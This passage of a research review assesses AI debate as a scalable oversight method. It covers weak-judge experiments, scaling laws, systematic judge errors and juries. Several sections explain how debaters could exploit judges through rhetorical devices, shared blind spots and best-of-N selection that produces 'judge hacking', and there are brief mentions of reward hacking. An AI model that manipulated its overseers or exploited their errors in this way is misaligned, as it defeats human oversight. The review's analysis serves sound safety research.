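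The gpt-oss judge handled a similar warning differently. The critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge answered with a table in which the program used a special rule for n = 0 and printed the right answer, but the code contained no such rule. The judge accepted the program with 99 percent confidence.

The critic's advantage over the judge at assessing solutions predicted the gains, and the judge's ability to solve the tasks did not. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59 percent of its programming problems and gained almost nothing. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good at assessing solutions as a judge that saw only the solution. Judges in those pairings also checked less when there was a critic. Because the two requirements, a better critic and a judge that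 keeps checking, held or failed together in all five pairings, the data can't show whether each one matters separately.

Another test supports the requirement that the critic be better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, and to a non-significant 1.9 with the simpler instructions. It shrank only because the stronger judge did better without a critic, while the score with debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85.

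The steady score raises some doubt about how much the judge contributes. In all three pairings that gained, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer could have used the critic's opinion alone with much the same result. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026, rewritten in June), a post about the same experiments, Elasky and colleagues say that judges are probably "just rubber stamping". The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identifies, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, since a critic makes more mistakes on hard ones, where the judge would struggle anyway.

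A judge checking 98 percent of the time is unlikely to be rubber-stamping, but it may run only the test the critic suggests. The checking rates are also fairly weak evidence, because Claude Opus labelled the transcripts with no human labels for comparison and the rates cover only correct verdicts.

### One critique did as well as a full debate

Elasky and colleagues also removed the speeches that followed the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases, and macro-F1 did not measurably change. For the Opus pairing, the estimated cost fell from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle.

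Giving the judge more text from the proposer's side does not replace a critic. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues tried two consultants who each wrote and defended their own solution. The larger Qwen pairing did not do significantly better with two consultants than with one, and the smaller pairing did 5.6 points worse.

The finding about rebuttals agrees with Kenton and colleagues' comparison of one round with three. It suggests that labels could be produced more cheaply, but it leaves largely untested the most important part of the theory, premise 4, which is that disputes narrow to something checkable. In the dispute over eight numbers, the judge couldn't check Bob's first objection directly, and only the later rounds narrowed it down. If one critique is enough, either the tasks didn't need this narrowing or the models didn't do it.

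Rebuttals might still matter in training, where debaters could learn to use them. Elasky and colleagues make no claim about this. Carro and colleagues credit a 2026 paper by Kenton and others with the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted.

### The mathematics results

In May, Elasky and colleagues left out mathematics. Mathematics benchmarks usually check only the final answer, and in pilot debates a critic had approved a correct answer after accepting its key step without verifying it. The June post adds macro-F1 scores on three sets of competition problems, after work to correct the answer key for one set.

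| Debaters / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues count the top two rows as successes, which brings the total to five of eight combinations of models and task. That is fair when debate is compared with consultancy, but the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it saw the solution with no speeches, and the smallest judge did better that way than with a debate. Hearing the proposer defend its work made all three judges worse, because they agreed with it too often. For gpt-oss, adding the critic only made up for that loss. Only the larger Qwen pairing did better with debate than with the solution alone. In the three pairings that showed gains earlier, on code and puzzles, debate beat the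 solution-only judge by at least 15 points.

One commenter objected to macro-F1 because it favours judges whose verdicts are more balanced, so debate could score higher just because its judges accept fewer solutions. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what judges would score if they guessed at random but accepted the same share of solutions. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, guessing would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a gap of one point, compared with 14 points for the real judges. They also computed Youden's J, the share of right solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts, which is zero on average for any judge who guesses. The difference in J between debate and consultancy was significant in all five successes. Plain accuracy was also higher in debate, by about 11 points on the puzzles, 7.6 on code with the larger Qwen pairing, and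 2.5 and 5.0 in the two mathematics successes. The choice of metric therefore doesn't explain the gains, though they are fairly small in mathematics.

### A grader or an adversary?

The same commenter's more basic complaint was that a critic who is free to agree with the proposer is not an adversary, so the set-up is just a "scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra machinery. On this view, oversight research needs to test what happens when the two sides are opposed.

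Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates are not adversarial. They chose the format because it allows a fair comparison with open consultancy, where nobody has to argue for something they think is false. They also described rewards that could turn the debate format into a game. When the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and otherwise neither gets anything. They plan to train models with these rewards and with the zero-sum rewards of ordinary debate.

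The commenter is right about what the experiment can show. The theoretical case for debate rests on incentives, because a debater who can win only by exposing a lie has a strong reason to look for one. A model that reviews a solution because it was instructed to may be a good reviewer, but we can't learn from this whether the rules of debate would keep it honest. The critics' most common mistake was to approve a wrong solution, which happened in 7 to 20 percent of the debates. An opponent rewarded for finding errors might have looked harder. The proposed rewards also depend on someone knowing when both sides are wrong. That is easy with an answer key, but without one the judge would have to catch an error that two stronger models had missed or failed to disclose.

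Still, a developer who wants better labels today may not care whether the critic is an adversary. Kenton and colleagues' open debate is closer to the theory because the second debater always has to oppose the first. Their open debate also helped judges reject wrong answers.

### Consultants who may change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the competition from debate. Two consultants start with different answers and look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. After each exchange, each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

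The questions came from three difficult multiple-choice benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 cases in which exactly one of the two consultants was right. The consultant pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Average accuracy was as follows.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate, with fixed positions | 49.2% |
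| Two consultants who never see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger consultant's answer | 64.6% |

One of the two consultants was always right, so a judge tossing a coin would have scored 50 percent. The judges here seem to have gained nothing from the debate, and they did better when the consultants did not respond to each other.

The score for disagreement resolution is harder to interpret because the judge had almost nothing to do. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then adopted their answer in 605 out of 607. The experiment therefore mainly measures how often two strong models reach the right answer through discussion. Trusting the stronger model, with no discussion or judge, would have worked slightly better. But discussion does help when neither consultant is stronger. After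 Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each consultant was right about half the time, disagreement resolution averaged about 59 percent across the twelve combinations of questions, consultants and judges, compared with about 42 percent for debate.

All of this assumes that the consultants are honest. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that debate would be just as vulnerable to a dishonest model. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume honesty, though they may be right about debate with these judges. If two models had agreed on a wrong answer, this judge would have accepted it nearly every time. With the GPT-4o and Claude consultants, debate also came out slightly ahead once the judge was stronger. The result is therefore decent evidence that very weak judges shouldn't referee contests between strong models, but not that they can supervise those models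 in some other way.

### How success falls as the gap grows

A weak judge might do well against slightly better debaters but fail against much better ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this decline. They had 13 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o, act as judges and debaters in every combination. The debates covered 20 questions from each of four datasets that Kenton and colleagues had also used. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A model rated 400 points above another wins about ten of every eleven votes between them.

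They then gave every model separate Elo ratings for its skill as a judge and as a debater. A judge wins by picking the right answer, and the debaters win if it picks the wrong one. On three of the four datasets, generally stronger models were better judges, but stronger debaters were no better at getting judges to pick the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues expected this, since the debaters work against each other, and they find it promising for oversight. Less encouragingly, it also means that stronger debaters didn't help the judge.

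Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds when the debaters are 400 points above the judge. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. With the best number of steps, the estimate for debate is 51.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for a judge who guesses. The estimate approaches 50 percent as the gap widens.

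The figure is rough. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so a gap of 400 is an extrapolation, and the study used only 20 questions per dataset. Chatbot Arena scores also reflect what people like, not only what models can do. But the direction fits Gemma 7B's poor results in Kenton and colleagues' study and the results of the smallest judges in the other experiments.

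### Can a small model stand in for a person?

In one use of these protocols, the small model is the actual judge rather than a stand-in for a human. Developers already train models on feedback from other models, and Elasky and colleagues designed their comparison with this in mind. The results bear directly on such automated training, but it is much less clear whether they also predict how well a person would judge a superhuman system.

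Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and compared how well people and weaker models judged the debates. People chose the right claim 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards, while consultancy didn't help them. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not quite significant. Results were also mixed when the experimenters planted prior beliefs in the model judges.

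This suggests that experiments with weak models as judges may underestimate how much debate can help people. But the comparison is uneven, because the people started below chance and had a lot of room to improve, whereas these two models already got most answers right. A fairer test would compare people and models that are equally accurate before the debate.

People also differ from small models in what they share with the debaters. Every pairing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments came from a single model family. A commenter on their post pointed out that a judge might find arguments from its own family easier to follow, but might also have the same blind spots. Elasky and colleagues thought the shared blind spots were more likely to matter and planned to test judges from other families. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its general ability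 would suggest, and wondered whether models favour their own family. A human judge belongs to no model family, and so could be better at catching errors that all the models share, or worse at following the argument.

The most useful lesson for human judges is probably that solving a problem and checking a criticism are different skills. Gemini 3 Flash could rarely find the rule behind a puzzle, but it could check a critic's objection against the example grids. Similarly, a person who couldn't have written a program can still run it on an input that a critic says will break it. But when an objection takes years of training to understand, a person may be like the gpt-oss judge, which had the right criticism but couldn't use it. Debate seems to help judges who need the critic's help but can check what it says. None of these experiments shows how many superhuman tasks would leave a person in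 that position.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that, before relying on debate, developers measure whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Developers could already do this with human judges on programming problems. On tasks that no person can solve, they would have no answer key to test the critic against, so they would have to assume that results from easier tasks carry over.

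## Systematic errors in human and model judges

In the dispute over eight numbers, Alice lost because the judge looked up the seventh entry and read it correctly. A judge who misread every 9 as a 10 would have accepted her false total. People make systematic mistakes like this, so premise 1 has to limit how many there can be and where they can occur.

### How many errors a debate can survive

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models the human judge as a function H that takes a small question x and returns an answer, with some randomness. A larger procedure breaks a hard problem into a tree of such questions and uses H to answer those at the ends of the branches. Running the whole procedure would require far too many human answers, and debate avoids most of them. But debate can only be as safe as the full procedure. Asking enough questions overcomes random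 errors. To avoid systematic errors, the procedure would have to find different questions that don't trigger them, which Irving considers a demanding requirement.

He proposes a weaker assumption. Let μ be a distribution over questions, meaning a description of how often each question comes up. The judge may be wrong in unknown places, as long as

Pr[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ,

where ε is some small number. Irving then changes the rules of debate to match. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, marks a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. Alice therefore has to win even if the judge's errors are in the worst possible places. With unlimited computing power on both sides, she can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives an ε-fraction of errors.

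The repair makes debate safer, but debaters can no longer reliably defend true claims that depend on only a few answers. In the example of the eight numbers, suppose each is a digit from 0 to 9 and Bob may control one lookup. Alice truthfully says that the total is 39. Bob marks the 9, narrows the dispute to it and says it is a 0, so Alice loses. She could have defended the claim that the total is at least 30, because changing one digit lowers the total by at most 9.

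The choice of distribution μ also matters a lot. It could be the questions people ordinarily face or the questions trained debaters bring to the judge. Suppose people answer 99 percent of ordinary questions correctly, and half a percent of ordinary questions are about vaccines. People could be wrong about every vaccine question, and the bound would still hold with ε = 1 percent. A debater who steered every dispute towards vaccines would then face a judge who is always wrong. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters bring, but further training could change those questions.

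The repair is also not yet practical, because Bob's set of marked questions is too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, named Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff after every question keeps his answers consistent, and sampling questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which questions will matter, and Irving is not sure how to avoid this.

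### Wei Dai's objection

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Measuring a judge's error rate requires correct answers to compare with, and for many questions we would want people to settle, their judgment is the only source of truth.

Irving gave two replies. In some cases, a developer could spend more to get more accurate answers, for example from a team of experts with plenty of time, and compare ordinary judges with them. Otherwise, the developer could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The first method needs a known μ and would miss any error that the experts share with everyone else. The second finds the largest ε at which the system still makes progress on useful work, without measuring people's errors. If that ε is 1 percent and people are wrong 5 percent of the time, the guarantee doesn't apply. Irving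 admits that this option "isn't amazing". So the objection mostly stands, and it is strongest for the questions for which people need oversight protocols.

Wei Dai also doubted that many interesting claims have arguments that survive an ε-fraction of errors. In his analogy, the judge is a perfect oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could mark all of them and stay within his limit. Alice would win only if she could prove her answer without the oracle. Irving's reply did not address this analogy. Many human questions are less isolated, since a historian can often approach a disputed date through dozens of documents. But a specialised question that depends on two or three facts seems to have this problem.

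No experiment has measured ε. In the studies with human judges, the judges decide a whole dispute, whereas in the theory the judge only has to settle one small claim at the end of it, so the studies' error rates of 30 or 40 percent are not estimates of ε. Those rates are more useful as evidence about whether people's mistakes follow patterns that a debater could exploit.

### Judges with strong beliefs

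People tend to favour what they already believe. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 factual claims about COVID-19. They screened 650 people and recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and could cite reference sources. Each session lasted three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, and the consultant argued for the right answer in half of the latter. The table shows judge accuracy before and after the sessions.

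| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about 7 points from debate. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics was not significant (p = 0.2). The groups differed mainly in how they responded to consultants. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer 39.5 percent of the time and sceptics did so 60.9 percent of the time. Perhaps people who distrust health authorities are also slower to trust an AI adviser.

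Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did, although only slightly in absolute terms. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they would have done better by always saying 50 percent.

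These results are good evidence that debate can work on a topic people feel strongly about, but weaker evidence that it corrects the errors strong feelings cause, because sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else. A judge who believes that masks work may still not know whether cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Rahman and colleagues also tried claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

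Carro and colleagues chose their topics so that a false general belief would lead to false specific ones. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market. The dataset has ten topics with ten subtopics each. About half of the judges began with the false general belief. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Each of the 507 participants joined only one session, so nobody could learn from an earlier debate.

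Judges' accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028), while accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 afterwards. For a group that small, the margin of error on 57.6 percent is about 10 points, so the judges may have done no better than guessing even after the debate. They also started 10 points below the consultancy group, and a 9-point gap in final accuracy between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. The study therefore supports the claim that debate can move people away from false beliefs, but not that it makes them reliable judges.

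In another version of the experiment, people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different subtopic of the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after, which was not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit transfers, because the final score is almost the same as when the question matched the debate. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is consistent with both full transfer and none.

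Confident judges were right more often. In the pooled data, verdicts were 61.3 percent accurate overall and 75.0 percent accurate when judges were at least 85 percent confident. A developer could discard verdicts below that threshold, but this would leave only 27.6 percent of all verdicts and give debaters a reason to make judges feel sure.

### Models that have been told what to believe

Carro and colleagues planted beliefs in model judges through their instructions, giving half of them the true general belief and half the false one. Debate mostly reinforced the belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent with the false one. Debate corrected some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's planted errors, raising its accuracy with the false belief from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. When no belief was planted, the accuracy of the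 small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent after it read debates.

It is unclear how closely a planted belief resembles a real one. The instructions asked the model to answer from a given perspective but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that held on to a false belief may just have been following the first instruction. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also link their null results to a condition identified by Elasky and colleagues, that the critic must be better than the judge at assessing answers.

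Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic about model judges. They gave GPT-4o personas that copied the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and it reached 78.5 percent accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew the persona. The human judges reached 70.1 percent, and GPT-4o without a persona reached 69.8 percent. However, the persona judges did not closely resemble the people they imitated. After a debate, they agreed with the corresponding humans 66.1 percent of the time, while two judges with these accuracies would agree about 61 percent of the time if their errors were independent. Developers probably can't find the errors that people make by testing personas.

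### Devices that move the verdict

A judge's existing beliefs are only one thing a debater could exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked at rhetoric. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had language models debate who was guilty, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some debates, one side used one of four devices:

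- anchoring, which puts favourable information early so that it colours what follows
- logical fallacies, such as straw men and false dilemmas
- professional-sounding jargon that adds no information
- extra length

This produced 68 debates, four without any device. The analysis covers 369 people who each read one debate, named a suspect, and earned a small bonus if they were right. On average, a device moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was significant alone, and the data showed no difference between them.

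The shift is probably real, but two features of the design limit what it shows about debate. First, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the speeches of the side using the device and left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent therefore could not point out the fallacy or translate the jargon, and debate is supposed to work because opponents can make such replies. Second, they tested every debate on six language models and kept it only if the device moved at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other. This selection may have made the devices stronger than average, although a debater trained to win would also keep the devices that work. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so their effect may not be purely rhetorical.

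Some participants seem to have resisted the device. The 88 who correctly identified the side using it chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected an argument may be quicker to call it biased.

The order of speakers appeared to have an even larger effect. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. However, the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap might exist because the first two stories were easier. A real order effect would be easy to fix by running every debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, whereas Irving's error bound is meant for mistakes that nobody has found yet.

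The devices are also a problem for the bound, in which error depends only on the question. Here people gave different verdicts on the same question depending on how a debater had worded the case. If debaters write what the judge reads, x has to include the wording. Manipulative wordings may be rare in the questions people normally face but common in those a trained debater produces.

### What if both sides use them?

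In every manipulated debate, only one side used a device. In real training, both debaters could. To see what would follow, it helps to look at how Liu and colleagues calculated the effect. They fitted the model

log [P / (1 − P)] = α + βX,

where P is the chance that the judge picks the side that speaks first. X is 1 if that side uses a device, −1 if the other side does, and 0 if neither does. The 8.6 points are the average change in P when X moves from 0 to 1 or from 0 to −1. Whether a device is in the honest or the dishonest side's hands therefore makes a difference of about 17 points.

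If both sides used equally effective devices, the effects would cancel in this model, and the honest side would win as often as in a debate without devices. The truth advantage only requires that the judge's biases don't help liars more than honest debaters. So the result doesn't show that debate would become less accurate if both debaters were free to use every device.

It doesn't show that debate would stay as accurate, either. The model's assumption that a device is worth the same to both sides may be wrong. An honest debater can use jargon and length, but can't use a fallacy without arguing dishonestly. Jargon may also help a debater with little evidence more than one whose evidence is already clear. If a device were worth 12 points to the dishonest side and 5 to the honest side, the honest side would lose about 7 points if both used it. Two long, technical speeches might also confuse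 the judge, which would push accuracy towards 50 percent without favouring either side. Testing this would take debates in which both sides use devices and, ideally, can respond to each other's.

Even if the effects cancelled perfectly and the verdicts were accurate, training could still produce a model with a lot of practice in manipulating people. Each debater does better by using a device whatever the other one does, so rewards for winning would teach both of them to use it. Liu and colleagues instructed their models to use the devices, so their study is not evidence that models learn such judge hacking from training.

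### Checking an answer you already expect to be right

Unlike the people in these studies, who had no particular reason to trust one side, a person supervising a capable system often trusts it because it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how this trust affects the way people check answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. The freelancers first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look into.

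The suggestions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73 percent with them and 74 percent without (p = 0.19). GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions, so participants could have done slightly better by agreeing with it every time. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39 percent of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction is decent evidence for an expert who knows where to look, but much weaker evidence for a beginner with 20 minutes. The research had some value, since participants' confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

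An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with 192 people and the weaker model GPT-3.5, resembled debate more closely. Everyone could chat with the model, and half also saw one argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69 percent of the time and people who also saw both arguments 73 percent, so neither group did better than if they had accepted the model's answers.

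Recchia and colleagues suspect that deference also explains part of a well-known positive result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model answered exam questions better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that people were right more often after shorter conversations. This is what you'd expect if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy raises the score, but it doesn't show a developer which of the accepted answers are wrong.

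This evidence suggests that consultancy is too weak a baseline for debate, although, as Recchia and colleagues make clear, none of it tests debate over several turns. Both Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues assigned their consultants the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always deferred to them would be right only half of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight protocol did better than people who heard a frontier model argue for the answer it preferred. Hiding the system's answer from the judge might reduce the bias, although people who know the system well may guess what it would say.

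### Juries

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue for using several judges instead of one. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may reduce this risk because its members don't all make the same errors.

When jurors err independently, a majority vote reduces error only if each juror is wrong less than half the time. If each is wrong 30 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 21.6 percent of the time and a vote of seven 12.6 percent. But if each is wrong 58.7 percent of the time, as people were before the debate in Carro and colleagues' study, a majority vote of three is wrong about 63 percent of the time.

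Correlated errors reduce the benefit, and the variance of a panel's average error shows by how much. Count a juror's error as 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that each of K jurors is wrong with probability e and that any two jurors' errors have correlation ρ. Each error then has variance e(1 − e), and each pair of errors has covariance ρe(1 − e). Averaging over the panel gives

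Var = (1/K) · e(1 − e) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

For e = 0.3, a single juror has a variance of 0.21. Seven independent jurors reduce it to 0.03, but seven jurors with a correlation of 0.5 reduce it only to 0.12. Dividing K by the term in square brackets gives the number of independent jurors that would have the same variance as the panel.

| Correlation | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 100 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
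| 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the correlation between jurors is ρ, a panel of any size is never better than 1/ρ independent jurors. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred jurors are about as good as two independent ones.

Model judges seem to share many of their mistakes. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had 16 small models mark other models' solutions using the reference answer. The best single judge was 89.55 percent accurate, and the best panel of three was 89.61 percent accurate. Three judges of about that quality would have reached roughly 97 percent if their errors were independent. Some of the shared mistakes may come from faulty benchmark labels, which would lower every judge's score, but panels of models still improve accuracy much less than their size suggests.

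Human judges may be more varied. Carro and colleagues regrouped their human verdicts into small juries and weighted each vote by the juror's confidence. The juries were right 45.8 percent of the time before the debate and 65.3 percent afterwards (p = 0.028), the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people. Unweighted voting went from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Most of this gain comes from the debate. Individual verdicts in the pooled data were 61.3 percent accurate after a debate, so voting added about 1 point and weighting about 3 more. The percentages suggest there were only 72 juries, too few to tell such small differences from chance.

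Discussion didn't reliably improve jurors' accuracy. In groups of people, accuracy was 63.0 percent before discussion and 62.2 percent after it. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent, mainly because panels in which most members started with the true belief abandoned it. A copy in the minority often gave in, somewhat more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Discussion did improve the accuracy of seven-member panels drawn from several models, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but their members also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

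The variance formula describes how much a panel's average error fluctuates, but the main worry about systematic errors is the average itself, which adding jurors doesn't change. If most people share a misconception, a larger jury is more certain to get that question wrong. Diversity also shrinks the set of questions on which the majority is wrong. If three jurors are each wrong on 3 percent of questions, the majority is also wrong on 3 percent when they all miss the same questions, but on only 0.26 percent when their errors are independent. Independent errors therefore make ε in Irving's bound more than ten times smaller.

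A dishonest debater would still look for the remaining 0.26 percent. Carro and colleagues could not test this because they assigned the statements their debaters argued for. Voudouris, Witte and Akata think the crucial test is the worst claims that a debater can reach. A jury could do well on assigned claims and still fail against a debater who has learned which mistakes most of its members share.

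## Optimising debaters to persuade

A debater that learns the judge's weaknesses is dangerous mainly if those weaknesses favour lies. Premise 2, the truth advantage, implies that they don't. If it holds, the honest side should stay ahead as debaters get better at winning, and might extend its lead. Researchers can test this without training a model by generating many arguments, keeping the ones most likely to convince the judge, and checking whether verdicts or answers become more accurate.

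### Best-of-N selection

This method is best-of-N selection, in which more draws mean stronger optimisation. One large pool of scored outputs is enough to calculate what any amount of selection would do. Rank the N outputs in the pool from 1, the lowest score, to N, the highest. Then draw n of them at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and keep the best. The output of rank r comes out on top with probability

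(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that every draw has rank r or lower, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. The difference is the chance that r is the highest rank drawn.

Suppose a judge scores five solutions to a problem and ranks them from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Only the solutions ranked 3 and 4 are correct, so the judge gave the highest score to a wrong solution.

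| Draws (n) | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 (right) | Rank 4 (right) | Rank 5 | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.6% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 48.8% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 10.1% | 89.3% | 10.7% |

With three draws, accuracy rises a little, because the judge ranks both right solutions above two of the three wrong ones. With ten draws, accuracy falls sharply, because the draws nearly always include the wrong solution that fools the judge. The judge's average score keeps rising as the number of draws grows, so selection alone can produce judge hacking, without any training.

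### Rating debaters by how often they win

Experimenters also need a measure of how good a debater is at winning. Most use Elo ratings. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means winning 76 percent of debates. To find the ratings, experimenters run a tournament and look for the numbers that best predict its results.

If each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping answers the second time, a high rating means that a debater tends to win whichever answer it defends. Calculating this rating doesn't require knowing the right answers. An experimenter who does know them can also give each debater separate ratings for defending right answers and wrong ones.

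Suppose a model has an Elo rating of 150 when it argues for the right answer and 50 when it argues for the wrong one. If it debates a copy of itself, the honest side leads by 100 points and will win 64 percent of the time. If optimisation adds 100 points to both ratings, the model becomes much more persuasive, but judge accuracy stays at 64 percent. Accuracy rises only if the model improves more at defending right answers than at defending wrong ones.

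### The result from 2024

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that judges reached more truthful answers when the debaters were more persuasive. The debates were about QuALITY stories that the judges could not read, and software verified the debaters' quotations. In each of three rounds, both sides wrote at the same time, using at most 150 words each. A consultant, arguing alone, could use 300.

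Researchers built 20 debaters from four language models. Some used best-of-N selection, writing up to 32 versions of each argument. GPT-4-Turbo, which like the judge had not seen the story, picked the most convincing version after scoring each one next to a stock reply in which the opponent simply claimed to be right. Gains from selection levelled off at about 16 versions. Other debaters revised their arguments after reading a critique, which helped less than selection.

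The debaters won more often when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When copies of the same debater argued against each other on a separate set of questions, judge accuracy also rose with the debater's rating. The trend held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates, although the arguments had not been selected to persuade those two models.

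The table shows judge accuracy with the most persuasive set-up, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 versions.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

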